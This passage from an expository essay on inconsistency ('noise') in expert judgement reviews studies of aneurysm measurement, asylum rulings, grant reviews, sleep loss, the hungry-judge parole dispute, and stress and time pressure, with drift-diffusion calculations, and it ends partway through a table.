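Researchers have measured occasion noise directly in medicine, where scans look much alike and a doctor may not notice a repeat. *Assessing accuracy and consistency in intracranial aneurysm sizing* (Planinc, Špegel and colleagues, 2024) examines how doctors measure aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst. Surgery is risky, so doctors often leave a small aneurysm alone and scan it again later. They usually consider treating it if it has grown by 1 mm or more.

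Four junior readers, all young doctors or medical students in their final years, each measured 126 aneurysms twice. A neuroradiologist with more than fifteen years of experience measured 63 twice. The two rounds were three weeks apart, and the researchers replaced the patients' names and shuffled the order so that nobody would recognise a scan. For aneurysms that had not burst, the differences between the neuroradiologist's first and second measurements had a standard deviation of 1.23 mm, compared with 1.65 to 2.68 mm for the junior readers. Each difference includes the noise from both measurements, so the noise in a single measurement is smaller, about 0.9 mm for the neuroradiologist.

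All five people therefore disagreed with themselves by more than the amount that counts as growth. If the differences follow a bell curve centred on zero, even the neuroradiologist would find growth of 1 mm or more in about one in five aneurysms that had not changed. A doctor who compares the old and new scans side by side may do better. Occasion noise was also larger than level noise in this task. The junior readers' average measurements were within 1 mm of the neuroradiologist's, which is less than the typical gap between two readings by the same junior. The relative sizes of the two kinds of noise could be quite different when the judgement is a prison sentence or an insurance premium rather than the edge of a blurred shape.

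Planinc and colleagues also calculated the intraclass correlation, a standard index of consistency. It was 0.94 for the neuroradiologist, which is excellent by the usual guidelines. The index is high because it compares the scatter with the differences in size between aneurysms, which were large. A patient with a single small aneurysm needs to know the scatter in millimetres.

### Asylum rulings

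Court records show noise in real decisions with serious consequences, though they show less of its structure. American immigration judges decide whether people who say they fear persecution at home may stay in the country. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed 140,000 decisions by 225 of these judges over four and a half years. Only one judge had heard each case, so the study could not compare different judges' decisions on the same case. It instead compared how often judges in the same court granted asylum to people of the same nationality. Colombians in Miami had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building.

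This comparison is fair if cases are assigned to judges by chance, because each judge then receives a similar mix of strong and weak claims. TRAC's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024), from a research project that publishes individual immigration judges' records, explains this reasoning and its limits. For example, some judges specialise in certain types of case, so their rates may differ for good reasons. In San Francisco, the most lenient of 50 judges denied 1.3% of claims and the strictest denied 91.6%. If all 50 had applied the same standard and decided 100 cases each, the minimum for inclusion, chance would have spread their rates over about 20 to 25 percentage points, so luck cannot explain the gap. But these are the two most extreme judges in a large court, and a typical pair would be much closer.

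Differences in overall grant rates reflect level noise. They hide pattern noise, because a judge who is strict with political claims and generous with religious ones can have the same overall rate as a colleague with the opposite tendencies. Comparing judges on claims from applicants of one nationality, as Ramji-Nogales and colleagues did, reveals some of this pattern noise. Occasion noise still can't be measured this way, because no judge hears the same claim twice as if for the first time.

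A judge's level can also change. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) follows 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout the fiscal years 2021 to 2026. Three-quarters of them denied a larger share of claims in 2026 than in 2021, and the average increase was 33 percentage points. Policy and the mix of applicants changed over those years, so the increase was not purely a change in the judges. An average over several years can therefore make two judges look different only because they served at different times. By June 2026, after the government had replaced much of the bench, judges across the country were denying 94% of claims. When judges deny nearly every claim, they have little room to disagree, so the noise must fall.

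### Norwegian grant reviews

Grant applications have an advantage over invented cases and court records because they are real and several experts score each one. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders, all on a scale from 1 to 7. After removing incomplete records and applications with too few comparable reviews, they analysed the remaining 89,284.

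The reviewers' scores were very noisy. Differences between applications accounted for only 18% to 29% of the variation in individual scores, depending on the funder. Averaging several reviews helps, but a funder would need 8 to 14 independent reviewers per application to reach the level of reliability that researchers usually call good, and these funders used between three and five on average. As with the aneurysms, the percentages depend partly on how much the cases differ. The funder with the lowest figure, 18%, also had the smallest average disagreement in points. Its applications all received similar scores, so even modest disagreement made up a large share of the variation. The 45% for the federal judges was probably higher because the cards contrasted extremes, such as no criminal record with twelve arrests.

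To find out where the disagreement came from, Hesselberg and colleagues then calculated how far each review's score was, in either direction, from the average score for that application. The typical distance was 0.57 points. Stable tendencies of individual reviewers explained 3.1% of the variation in these distances, and differences between applications explained 24.1%. The model could not attribute another 55.2% to anything. Most of the rest was associated with the funder, but that share fell from 17.0% to 0.5% when the researchers left out one funder with only twelve reviewers.

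The 3.1% and 55.2% are shares of the variation in the size of disagreement, so they should not be read as level noise and as pattern and occasion noise. Suppose that two reviewers score every application together and one always gives exactly 1 point less than the other. All the noise between them is level noise, but both are always 0.5 points from their shared average. Because the distances do not vary, the analysis would find no reviewer effect. Similarly, the 24.1% reflects differences in how much applications divide reviewers, not differences in their quality.

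To test for level noise more directly, the researchers adjusted every reviewer's scores to remove general strictness or leniency, and the average distance fell by only about 1.5%. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, level noise would make up about 3% of the total noise squared, far less than among the federal judges. That may be an underestimate, because the average score of someone who reviewed only a few applications depends heavily on which ones they were, and adjusting for it can introduce new errors. Still, Hesselberg and colleagues are probably right that funders would gain little from correcting for strict and lenient reviewers. Most of the disagreement comes from how particular reviewers respond to particular applications. Some of it may be useful to a funder, and because nobody scored the same application twice, the study cannot show how much would persist on another day.

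Reviewers whom funders had chosen for their specialist knowledge disagreed about 15% more than panel members, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Reviewers required to examine the application in depth disagreed about 6% less.

### Do invented cases exaggerate noise?

Critics of noise audits object that experts who judge invented cases lack their usual information and have nothing at stake. A federal judge normally reads a long report on the offender and sees the person in court. Judges given only seven facts on a card may fill the gaps with different assumptions and therefore choose different sentences. An underwriter who knows that no customer will pay the premium may give it less thought.

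Clancy and colleagues accepted that more information might have reduced the disagreement, and they described their figures as indications rather than precise measurements of disparity in real courts. In their defence, they cited earlier studies in which people deciding on sentences and parole relied on no more than about five factors or groups of factors. They also compared their results with an analysis of actual sentences. For bank robbery, four factors ranked in the same order of importance in both, with criminal record first and plea last. This is good evidence that judges treated the cards much like real cases on average, but it does not show that they disagreed as much in real cases, which is what the critics doubt.

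A better test is to measure the noise in actual sentences, as Anderson, Kling and Stith did for federal judges with comparable caseloads. In 1986 and 1987, before the sentencing guidelines, the average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months. In the first years under the guidelines, they differed by about 11%. The level noise in the experiment with the cards implies that two judges' averages would typically differ by around 40%.

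So the critics have a point, at least about the size of level noise in sentencing. The comparison is rough, because the two studies covered different years and crimes, and the real sentences were much shorter. Plea agreements and recommendations from other officials, which the cards deliberately left out, may also make real sentences more alike. The 17% includes only level noise. A judge who is hard on robbers and easy on fraudsters can have an ordinary average, and in the experiment this kind of disagreement was larger than the differences in general severity.

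Invented cases can also understate noise. Every judge in the experiment received the same summary of the facts, whereas in court they might have formed different views of what had happened. Each judge also worked through all the cards in one interview of about ninety minutes, so the study could not measure changes in a judge's sentencing from one week to the next. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, experiments generally make judgements comparable by simplifying the information judges would normally have, while studies of real decisions keep that information but make comparison difficult.

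Substantial noise also appears in real cases. The Miami judges had complete files and live testimony, and their rulings could determine whether someone was sent back into danger. The Norwegian reviewers scored real applications for real money, and the English mammogram readers were deciding whether to recall actual patients. It is still uncertain how far the figure from a particular audit, such as the underwriters' 55%, applies to everyday work. An organisation can check this by adding copies of closed cases to its experts' normal queue, so that the experts have the usual information and believe their decisions will have the usual consequences. This works for scans, claims and applications, which arrive as files, but not for court hearings, where a defendant would have to appear twice.

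## What fatigue and lost sleep do to expert judgement

An organisation can measure occasion noise by adding copies of closed cases to its experts' queue, but it still has to find out why an expert answers differently the second time. Tiredness is an obvious possible cause, and it can mean lost sleep, long hours on one task, or decision fatigue, the supposed wearing down of judgement by making decisions. If decision fatigue is real, a judge's twentieth ruling of the day will be worse than the second even after a good night's sleep, and worse than it would be after an equally long day of reading.

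Tiredness could add bias to judgements, noise, or both. Suppose that a judge passes the right sentence when rested, adds two months when tired, and is tired for half of all cases. The tired sentences have a bias of two months and no noise. Over the whole caseload, the bias is only one month, but there is also one month of noise, because the error in each sentence is one month away from the average error. For a defendant who cannot choose the hour of the hearing, the judge's fatigue is occasion noise. A different judge might, when tired, add two months to some sentences and take two months off as many others, which would add noise without bias.

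### How evidence builds up to a decision

Laboratory studies of tired people often ask them to choose quickly between two answers, then analyse the choices with the drift-diffusion model. In this model, a person keeps a running total of evidence moment by moment. Each new piece of evidence is unreliable, so the total wobbles, but over time it drifts towards the correct answer. The person says yes when the total reaches an upper boundary and no when it reaches a lower one.

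The drift rate, v, is the average speed at which the total moves towards the correct answer. The distance between the boundaries, a, is a measure of how much evidence the person requires. If the total starts halfway between the boundaries, and the random variation in the evidence has a variance of 1 per second, then

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−va))

average decision time = (a / 2v) × (1 − e^(−va)) / (1 + e^(−va))

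The table applies these formulas to four invented people. (Real response times are longer, because people also need time to see the image and move a finger.)

| Person | Drift rate (v) | Boundary distance (a) | Correct answers | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 1 | 2 | 88% | 0.76 seconds |
| Slow evidence | 0.5 | 2 | 73% | 0.92 seconds |
| Hasty | 1 | 1 | 73% | 0.23 seconds |
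| Slow evidence, extra caution | 0.5 | 4 | 88% | 3.05 seconds |

The hasty person and the person who accumulates evidence slowly make the same number of mistakes, and only their response times show that the causes differ. Someone who accumulates evidence at half the speed of a rested person can be just as accurate, but needs four times as long for each decision.

A lower drift rate or a shorter distance between the boundaries increases both misses and false alarms, much as a loss of sensitivity would. Moving the starting point is more like shifting the criterion. If the rested person's total starts 40% of the way from the middle to the "yes" boundary, hits rise from 88% to 96% and false alarms from 12% to 29%. Researchers who fit the model to tired people's answers can therefore ask whether the evidence has become worse, whether people have become less careful, or whether they now lean towards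 one answer.

### A night without sleep

Lost sleep has the clearest effects. Scullin, Hebl and colleagues (2020) note in *Experimental sleep loss, racial bias, and the decision criterion to shoot* that researchers have known for decades that people short of sleep respond more slowly and have more lapses of attention. A lapse makes one response very late, but the next may be normal, so lapses make response times more variable as well as longer on average.

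*Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation* (Schlitter, Beauchamps and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-day laboratory study of 40 healthy adults. The participants slept normally, stayed awake for 40 hours, spent three hours in bed, and then had a full eight-hour night. At ten each morning they held down a mouse button and released it when an image appeared. In the hardest version of the task, they had to release it only if the image had the right colour and showed the right kind of thing, living or non-living.

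After the night without sleep, participants were slower, their response times varied more, and they made more errors. Their drift rate fell in the hardest version of the task but did not change detectably in a simpler, colour-only version. After the three-hour recovery night, errors, response times and their variability were all still above the starting level, and the drift rate in the hardest version was still low. (Schlitter and colleagues write in their abstract that reaction time had recovered by then, but their results show that it had not.) The distance between the boundaries had also shrunk, which means that participants were settling for less evidence when their evidence was worse. After the eight-hour night, everything returned to normal.

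Errors and response times also rose together, with a correlation of 0.62. If people had differed only in caution, the slower ones would have made fewer errors. The correlation suggests that much of the difference lay in how well they took in the evidence, so lost sleep probably does add noise. There are also signs of a bias towards releasing the button. Participants more often released it too early or for the wrong image, but they didn't miss more of the images that called for a release. A pure loss of sensitivity would normally increase both kinds of mistake.

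The model's estimates are rough because each version had only 16 trials a day. No group slept normally throughout, so practice or boredom could explain some of the changes, although the last day's results closely matched the first day's. Releasing a mouse button is also very different from making a diagnosis.

An experiment with gambles shows a subtler change. Mullette-Gillman, Kurnianingsih and Liu (2015), in *Sleep deprivation alters choice strategy without altering uncertainty or loss aversion preferences*, tested 29 people after a night's sleep and after a night awake. Participants repeatedly chose between a sure amount and a gamble. For instance, a 25% chance of $50 is worth $12.50 on average, which is more than a sure $5. Working this out takes some effort, and it is easier to notice that 25% is a poor chance and refuse the gamble.

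When the gambles were for gains, sleep-deprived participants relied less on what the gamble was worth and more on the chance of winning. Their general appetite for risk and their aversion to losses did not change. They preferred different gambles, an effect that a study looking only for more or less caution would have missed. In an expert, such a change would raise some judgements and lower others depending on the case. This is occasion noise, even though the change follows a rule. The finding that risk appetite did not change is less secure than it looks, because Mullette-Gillman and colleagues had to exclude six or seven people whose choices in the gains task gave no usable measure. They also tested the sleep-deprived participants two and a half hours earlier in the morning than the rested ones.

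### Short sleep and the decision to shoot

Most professionals rarely work after a whole night awake, but many sleep too little for several nights in a row. Scullin and colleagues randomly assigned 40 young adults to go to bed at 10:30 pm or 1:30 am from Monday to Friday, and everyone got up at 7:30. The late group averaged 6.2 hours of sleep a night and the early group 7.7. On Friday they all played a simulation in which men appeared on a screen, some armed and some not, and the participant had to decide within a short time limit whether to shoot. (Time pressure has effects of its own, but both groups had the same limit.)

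The groups differed significantly in their criterion but not in their sensitivity, which is the ability to tell armed men from unarmed ones. The criterion averaged -0.155 after short sleep and -0.025 after normal sleep, and a negative criterion means a readiness to shoot. With this difference, a person with a sensitivity of 2 would shoot about three more of every 100 armed men and about three more of every 100 unarmed men after short sleep.

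This is bias rather than noise, because the short sleepers moved in the same direction on average. If their criterion had varied more from trial to trial, their measured sensitivity should have dropped. But with only 20 people in each group, a moderate drop could have gone unnoticed, and the shift in the criterion only narrowly reached statistical significance.

The shift also depended on race. Rested participants were more reluctant to shoot White men than Black men, and short sleep removed that extra reluctance. Scullin and colleagues describe two other studies with different racial patterns. In one, newly recruited police officers who slept little were readier to shoot Black targets in particular. In the other, students who had stayed up all night shot more unarmed men regardless of race. People short of sleep shot more readily in all three studies. Scullin's participants were not police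 officers, though, and training might protect officers to some extent.

### The parole-board dispute

The best-known evidence for decision fatigue comes from Israeli parole hearings. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight experienced judges on 50 days. The judges spent about six minutes on each case, and two meal breaks divided each day into three sessions. They approved about 65% of requests at the start of each session and almost none at the end.

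Danziger and colleagues suggested that making decisions depletes judges' mental resources, and that depleted judges fall back on the easiest answer, leaving things as they are. Approvals took 7.4 minutes, compared with 5.2 for refusals, and needed longer written rulings. Nearly half of the refusals only postponed the decision. The people involved seemed unaware of the pattern, as 15 of the 16 parole board members the researchers asked said that the order of cases made no difference.

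The data cannot cleanly separate the effect of deciding cases from that of sitting in court. When Danziger and colleagues analysed the number of cases and the minutes elapsed together, only the number of cases mattered, which they took as a hint that deciding tired the judges. But the two measures rose together, with a correlation of 0.72. The drop to almost zero also depends on how much of each session is counted. The published graph covers the first 95% of the cases in each session. With only 80% of the cases, the drop is about 45 percentage points rather than 65, according to the paper's supplement.

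The argument depends on strong and weak cases being equally likely to come late in a session. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard challenged this in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* (2011), after examining the original data, collecting another 227 decisions and interviewing lawyers, a judge and others involved in the hearings. They reported that boards try to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually go last. These prisoners made up about a third of the cases and succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. Lawyers with several clients might also present their strongest cases first.

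This ordering would make approvals fall even if judges never tired, but it cannot explain the whole drop. If only prisoners with lawyers appeared at the start of a session and only those without appeared at the end, approvals would drop from 35% to 15%, less than a third of the drop Danziger and colleagues reported.

The original authors replied that the pattern remained when they took legal representation into account. But they did not report how much smaller the effect became, as Chatziathanasiou (2022) points out in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*. They also denied that boards grouped cases by prison, but they had records of the prisons for only five of the 50 days.

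In *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, Glöckner (2016) showed that a judge who never tires could produce much of the pattern just by managing time sensibly. He simulated 10,000 cases in random order, with 36% deserving approval, and gave approvals and refusals the different average lengths seen in the real hearings. The simulated judge worked in sessions of about an hour and took a break rather than start a case that would run over.

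Cases that end in approval tend to take longer, so fewer of them fit into the last few minutes of a session. In Glöckner's example, when five minutes remain, 46% of the refusals would still fit but only 12% of the approvals. Approvals therefore make up about 13% of the cases that fit, compared with 36% of all cases. The case that did not fit opens the next session, so approvals are unusually common right after a break. The simulated judge's approval rate fell from about 45% to almost zero over a session.

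This can happen in a real court only if somebody guesses how long the next case will take. Danziger and colleagues say that judges knew nothing about it in advance, while Glöckner replies that a thick file or the presence of a lawyer could be enough of a clue. His simulation still showed a drop in approvals of roughly 15 percentage points without such foresight, when he let neighbouring rulings resemble each other slightly and, like Danziger and colleagues, discarded the last 5% of each session. Approvals tend to take longer, so a judge is more likely to run out of time during one, and discarding the final cases removes too many of them.

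Glöckner estimated that time management could explain only 15 to 45 percentage points of the drop. His simulated sessions began with an approval rate of 45%, not 65%, and the high rate first thing in the morning is hard to attribute to a case held over from the previous session. He also argued that the original effect was too large to be caused by mental depletion. It amounts to almost two standard deviations, whereas 23 laboratories that jointly tested depletion on 2,142 people found an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations, which they could not distinguish from zero.

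A newer study of the same parole system suggests a smaller effect. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025), whose team includes two of the original researchers, analysed 804 rulings from 82 days between 2005 and 2008. The approval rate fell from 60% to around 30% over a session. This time the researchers kept the last cases of each session. The fall remained when they analysed prisoners with and without lawyers separately, and they found little sign that judges were aiming for a fixed session length.

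The order of cases probably matters in these hearings, but less than half as much as the famous graph suggests. Fatigue is one possible reason, along with hunger, mood and remaining differences between early and late cases. The 2025 study also gives some evidence on whether the late refusals were mistakes, which a lower approval rate alone can't show. Meier and colleagues estimate that prisoners who got parole because they appeared early were less likely to return to prison than similar prisoners who appeared late and were not released. If that is right, the late refusals did harm. But the estimate assumes that the order of cases is arbitrary, which is disputed.

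### Swedish nurses at the end of a shift

A better test would give tired and rested experts the same mix of cases at the same time of day. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, found these conditions at Sweden's medical advice line, 1177. Nurses there answer calls one after another and rate each patient's need for care on a five-level scale, from "wait" to "immediately". The researchers developed their methods on an earlier set of calls, and a journal accepted their plan before they received the new data. Those data covered more than 230,000 calls and 174 nurses.

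The researchers predicted that tired nurses would more often choose the rating they usually gave for a type of complaint, such as chest pain. Patients with the same symptoms would then get different advice depending on which nurse answered the phone, which is noise between nurses. The researchers also predicted that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings, because sending a patient to a doctor is safer and easier than asking further questions. A general rise in ratings would be a bias.

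The morning and afternoon shifts overlap in the early afternoon, and the system gives incoming calls to whichever nurse is free. By then, morning nurses had worked for 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, while afternoon nurses had worked for just over half an hour and taken about four. The comparison therefore tests the effects of long hours and many decisions together. Andersson and colleagues also compared calls just before and just after breaks of 8 to 40 minutes, using only busy periods with at least five calls in quick succession both before and after the break.

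Neither prediction held. Before a break, nurses chose their usual rating slightly less often and gave slightly lower urgency ratings than after it, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. In the overlapping shifts, the differences went in the predicted direction but were very small. The researchers summarised each test with a Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. In all four tests, the data were more than 22 times as probable if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect.

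That figure somewhat overstates the evidence. A Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the rival hypothesis allows. Andersson and colleagues used a rival hypothesis so broad that an effect of 10 points would have been unsurprising, even though the scale runs only from 0 to 4. When the rival hypothesis is that broad, a small real effect looks like no effect. A rival hypothesis in which effects of about 0.3 points are typical would have fit the urgency ratings from the overlapping shifts about as well as the hypothesis of no effect.

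In the overlapping shifts, the tired nurses' ratings were 0.07 points higher on average, with a plausible range from zero to about 0.15. A slight increase is therefore possible, but a large one is not. The nurses' average ratings were no more scattered on the tired shift and, if anything, were a little closer together. The study did not measure whether the same nurse would rate the same call differently when tired, so it cannot exclude occasion noise.

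The result may not apply everywhere. The nurses used software that guides them through a patient's symptoms, which could keep their ratings steady when they are tired. Andersson and colleagues inferred tiredness from hours and calls instead of asking the nurses how they felt, and had to use gaps between calls to guess when a nurse had taken a break. A working day is also much less tiring than a night without sleep.

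### Why other studies find an effect

Many studies report decision fatigue. Andersson and colleagues cite research in which doctors prescribed more antibiotics and opioids later in the day, and in which financial forecasters became less accurate and rounded their figures more often after making many decisions. Members of their team had earlier studied an orthopaedic clinic where surgeons scheduled an operation for about 40% of the first patients in a half-day shift and about 20% of the last.

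Such patterns can arise because the cases change during the day. Patients with a sudden infection may take the late appointments, while those with routine check-ups book the mornings. An analyst may leave the difficult companies until the afternoon. In the Swedish data, nurses gave 14.8% of calls the highest urgency rating at around eight in the morning, 19.3% at around six in the evening and 21.1% at around midnight. Using the time of day as a measure of fatigue would have shown a substantial effect, but the effect nearly disappeared when tired and rested nurses took calls from the same pool. People probably call about different problems at night, when their local clinic is closed.

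Flexible analysis can also produce false effects. A researcher can measure fatigue by the hour, the number of cases or the time since a break, and look for changes in several outcomes. Even if none of the effects is real, twelve independent tests have a 46% chance of producing at least one result that passes the usual 5% threshold. The theory rules out few results, because tired people might hurry or might need longer. Andersson and colleagues found both in their exploratory analysis. Calls were slightly longer just before a break and slightly shorter among nurses at the end of their shift, and either result alone could have been published as evidence of decision fatigue.

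These criticisms do not refute every study that found an effect of fatigue. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* reports that tired credit officers made worse decisions at a bank where software, not the officers, set the order of cases. Random queues prevent officers from saving hard cases for later, but riskier applications could still arrive at certain hours. The researchers therefore also tested whether the time of day predicted which customers repaid their loans. Fatigue may matter more in some jobs than others, but the Swedish result makes it unlikely that a few hours of ordinary decisions substantially change every expert's judgement.

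### The hungry judge as an argument for AI

The parole study has long been cited in debates about AI in courts. Kahneman edited it for the journal and described it in his bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Chatziathanasiou found it cited in academic articles, policy papers and opinion pieces, often in reply to concerns that risk assessment software is biased. The economist Jennifer Doleac, for example, argued that judges are biased too, since they are far less lenient just before lunch.

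Chatziathanasiou calls this "problem gerrymandering", which means describing a problem so that a favoured solution looks necessary. If a late lunch really made judges keep people in prison, almost any software would be an improvement, and its risks would seem minor. Those risks include bias against certain groups, commercial secrecy about how the software works, and judges who trust it too much. He also warns that exaggerated stories weaken public trust in the courts. The far-right party Alternative für Deutschland used the study to demand that Germany put its judges on a "diet", in the hope of harsher sentences.

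His conclusion that the evidence shows no hungry-judge effect was too strong even in 2022, because Glöckner had explained only part of the drop, and the newer parole data make it harder to defend. His objection to the policy argument does not depend on that conclusion. Anyone who wants to use AI to make rulings more consistent can cite much better evidence of inconsistency in courts, such as the federal judges who gave very different sentences for identical cases. If late hearings are the problem, the same tired judge would still make the decision and could ignore a risk score. Meier and colleagues suggest mandatory breaks, which would be cheaper and would not introduce the software's biases.

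## What stress and time pressure do to expert judgement

Acute stress, time pressure and overload are different conditions, but a doctor treating a cardiac arrest probably faces all three. The doctor has to decide immediately, whereas a parole board can take a break when its members are tired.

Acute stress is a short-lived response of body and mind to a real or perceived threat. *Uncertain Drop vs. Socially Evaluated Cold Pressor* lists its usual signs: heart rate and blood pressure rise, the adrenal glands release the hormone cortisol, and the person feels tense or anxious. Time pressure means having less time than one would choose to take. Mental workload is how much a person has to attend to and keep in mind at once. These conditions don't always occur together. A chess player with one minute left may be calm, and a patient waiting for a biopsy result can be very stressed with nothing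 to do.

Many studies mix stress, time pressure and heavy workload, which makes their results hard to interpret. If emergency doctors make more mistakes during a rush, they may be anxious, but they also have less time for each patient and more patients to remember. Training might help if anxiety causes the mistakes, but if the cause is lack of time, the hospital needs more doctors. Laboratory studies can have the same problem. Buckert, Schwieren and colleagues (2014), in *Acute stress affects risk taking but not ambiguity aversion*, note that researchers who put people under time pressure have rarely measured their bodily responses, so it is unclear whether the participants were stressed.

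### Cold water and mock job interviews

To study stress separately from time pressure, researchers usually induce stress first and then give everyone the same task with the same time limits. In the cold-water test, participants hold an arm in water at 0 to 4 °C for about three minutes, while a comparison group uses lukewarm water. In the Trier Social Stress Test, they give a speech as if applying for a job and then do mental arithmetic aloud, in front of cameras and a panel in white coats that shows no reaction. Some laboratories combine the two. Simon, Jiryis and Admon (2021), in *Now or Later*, had participants alternate between cold water and counting backwards from 2,043 in steps of 17, while an experimenter criticised them however well they did.

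The researchers then check saliva samples for cortisol. Cortisol rises slowly, so the timing of the task matters, and many people show little or no rise. Buckert and colleagues put 55 people through the speaking test, and 29 did not reach the threshold for a cortisol response. A study can therefore find no effect partly because half of its "stressed" group had only a weak bodily reaction.

### A change in taste or a loss of consistency

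In most of these experiments, people choose between gambles. Stress could bias their choices by making the group as a whole more or less willing to take risks than it would be when calm, or it could add noise by making their choices less consistent.

Counting how often people gamble confuses a change in their risk preferences with an increase in their mistakes, as Parslow and Rose (2022) explain in *Stress and risk*. Suppose people face ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, and stress makes them pick the wrong one a fifth of the time without changing their preferences. Someone who prefers the safer lottery in eight of the ten would make 6.8 safe choices on average instead of 8, and would seem to have become bolder. Someone who prefers it in only two would make 3.2 safe choices on average instead of 2, and would seem to have become more cautious.

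*Acute stress does not affect risky monetary decision-making* (Sokol-Hessner, Raio and colleagues, 2016) is the most careful attempt to separate taste from consistency. The researchers tested 120 people on two days, about five days apart. Thirty had the cold-water test on both days, thirty had lukewarm water on both, and sixty had one of each. Each day they made 150 choices for real money. Most were between nothing and a coin toss that would win one amount or lose another, and the rest were between a sure gain and a coin toss for a larger gain.

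The researchers then fitted a model with three numbers for each person:

value of winning x = x^ρ

value of losing x = −λx^ρ

probability of choosing the gamble = 1 / (1 + e^(−μd))

Here d is the value of the gamble (the average of its two outcomes) minus the value of the sure option. ρ is risk attitude, and a ρ below 1 means each extra dollar matters less than the one before, which makes people cautious about gains. λ is loss aversion, the extra weight a person gives to losses. The average participant had a ρ of 0.92 and a λ of 2.22, so they would need a possible win of about $24 to accept an even chance of losing $10.

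The parameter μ measures how consistently a person chooses the better option. If a gamble is better than the alternative by one unit of value, someone with a μ of 3 takes it 95% of the time and someone with a μ of 1 takes it 73% of the time. If it is worse by one unit, they take it 5% and 27% of the time. The less consistent person therefore turns down more gambles that are better than the alternative and takes more that are worse.

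Cold water raised cortisol but barely changed the three estimates. Risk attitude was 0.92 with and without stress, loss aversion was 2.19 with stress and 2.22 without, and consistency was 25.8 with stress and 25.9 without. The size of the consistency estimate depends on how the money is scaled, so only the comparison matters. The margins of error make an average change in consistency of more than about 17% unlikely. The method could detect changes, since people were about a third more consistent on the second day, and also more averse to losses, whether or not they were stressed.

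Parslow and Rose reached a similar result with the speaking test. They had predicted that stress would make people take more risks and more mistakes. Their 194 students chose between two lotteries 20 times, and the riskier lottery became steadily better down each list, so that anyone who switched back to the safer one after choosing it was being inconsistent. Stressed students chose the safer lottery 13.2 times on average, compared with 12.7 for the others, and switched back 1.6 times rather than 2.0. Both differences could easily be chance. The data were only about three times as probable if stress had no effect on switching back as if it had some effect, so a small change remains possible. (Parslow and Rose say that Sokol-Hessner and colleagues did not separate risk attitude from consistency, but the model above does.)

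Stress can add noise without changing the average judgement if it makes some people bolder and others more cautious. Simon and colleagues found signs of this in choices between money now and a larger sum later. They tested 150 women before and after stress, and divided the 132 with complete data into thirds. In one third, the share of choices for immediate money rose by 13 percentage points on average, and in another it fell by 6. Some spread appears whenever people take a test twice, but both of these groups also released more cortisol than the women whose choices hardly changed, which suggests that stress pushed the two groups in opposite directions. The relationship was weak, with cortisol accounting for about 5% of the differences in how much the women's choices changed. A pooled analysis by Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues (2024), *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*,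 found no consistent shift in such choices, as one would expect if individual shifts cancel out.

### Why other experiments find a shift

Other experiments have found that stress changes risk-taking, but in opposite directions. Buckert and colleagues found that people gambled more for gains under stress, but only among the 26 with a clear cortisol response, who may have differed from the rest to begin with. In *Prolonged Effects of Acute Stress on Decision-Making under Risk*, Yamakawa, Ohira and colleagues (2016) tested 26 men two hours after the stress and found that they gambled less for gains.

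Differences in timing might explain the conflicting results, but the evidence on timing conflicts too. Buckert and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more cautious 5 and 18 minutes after stress but took more risks after 28 minutes. In *Acute stress alters individual risk taking in a time-dependent manner*, a study of 352 people, risk-taking rose immediately after the stress but not 20 or 45 minutes from its onset.

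Newer studies haven't settled whether stress makes choices noisier. Gray, Malone and Shields (2025), in *Acute stress differentially influences risky decision-making processes by sex*, randomly assigned 147 people to stress or a comparison condition and found more risk-taking under stress. In men, loss aversion almost disappeared. In women, choices also became more random, which is some of the clearest evidence that stress adds noise. However, the choices were hypothetical, according to the University of Arkansas's *People Make Riskier Choices When Stressed, and Here's Why*, and splitting participants by sex and condition leaves fewer than 40 people in a typical group. *Acute stress reduces risk-aversion by changing magnitude perception* also reports more risk-taking under stress, but no change in consistency.

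Pooled analyses suggest that any general effect of stress on decisions is small. Starcke and Brand combined 32 datasets from 1,829 people in 2016 and found that choices were riskier and worse under stress. *Urban noise-induced stress and decision-making* (Ríos-Flórez, Parra Restrepo and Vivares-Serna, 2026) quotes an effect of 0.26 standard deviations from that analysis for tasks in which taking risks is a losing strategy. Buckert and colleagues point out that in two popular tasks of this kind, the riskier options always pay less on average. Someone who chooses at random in such a task will take more risks than someone who plays it well, so some of the apparent appetite for risk could be noise.

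*Unpacking the Link Between Hormonal Fluctuations and Risk-Taking* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) pooled 66 results on cortisol from 3,933 people. The average association with risk-taking was -0.04 standard deviations, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The analysis included people's natural cortisol levels as well as experiments, so it tests the hormone and not stress as a whole, but it is evidence against the simple idea that a surge of cortisol makes people reckless.

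### Deciding with less time

The effects of time pressure are easier to predict than those of stress. In the drift-diffusion model, a person gathers evidence until the total reaches a boundary, then decides. Deciding sooner means relying on less evidence, which makes the decision less accurate (the speed-accuracy trade-off). It also gives the person's prior beliefs more influence, because there is less evidence to correct them.

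Suppose two police officers have to judge whether people are armed, and both gather evidence at the same speed as the rested person in the last section. One starts out thinking there is a 60% chance that a person is armed, which puts them slightly nearer to the "yes" boundary than the other, who thinks the chances are even. The table shows what happens when each officer decides on the usual amount of evidence and when a deadline halves the distance between the boundaries.

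| Belief beforehand | Distance between boundaries | Armed people identified | Unarmed people judged armed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% armed | Normal | 88% | 12% |
| 50% armed | Half | 73% | 27% |
| 60% armed | Normal | 93% | 19% |
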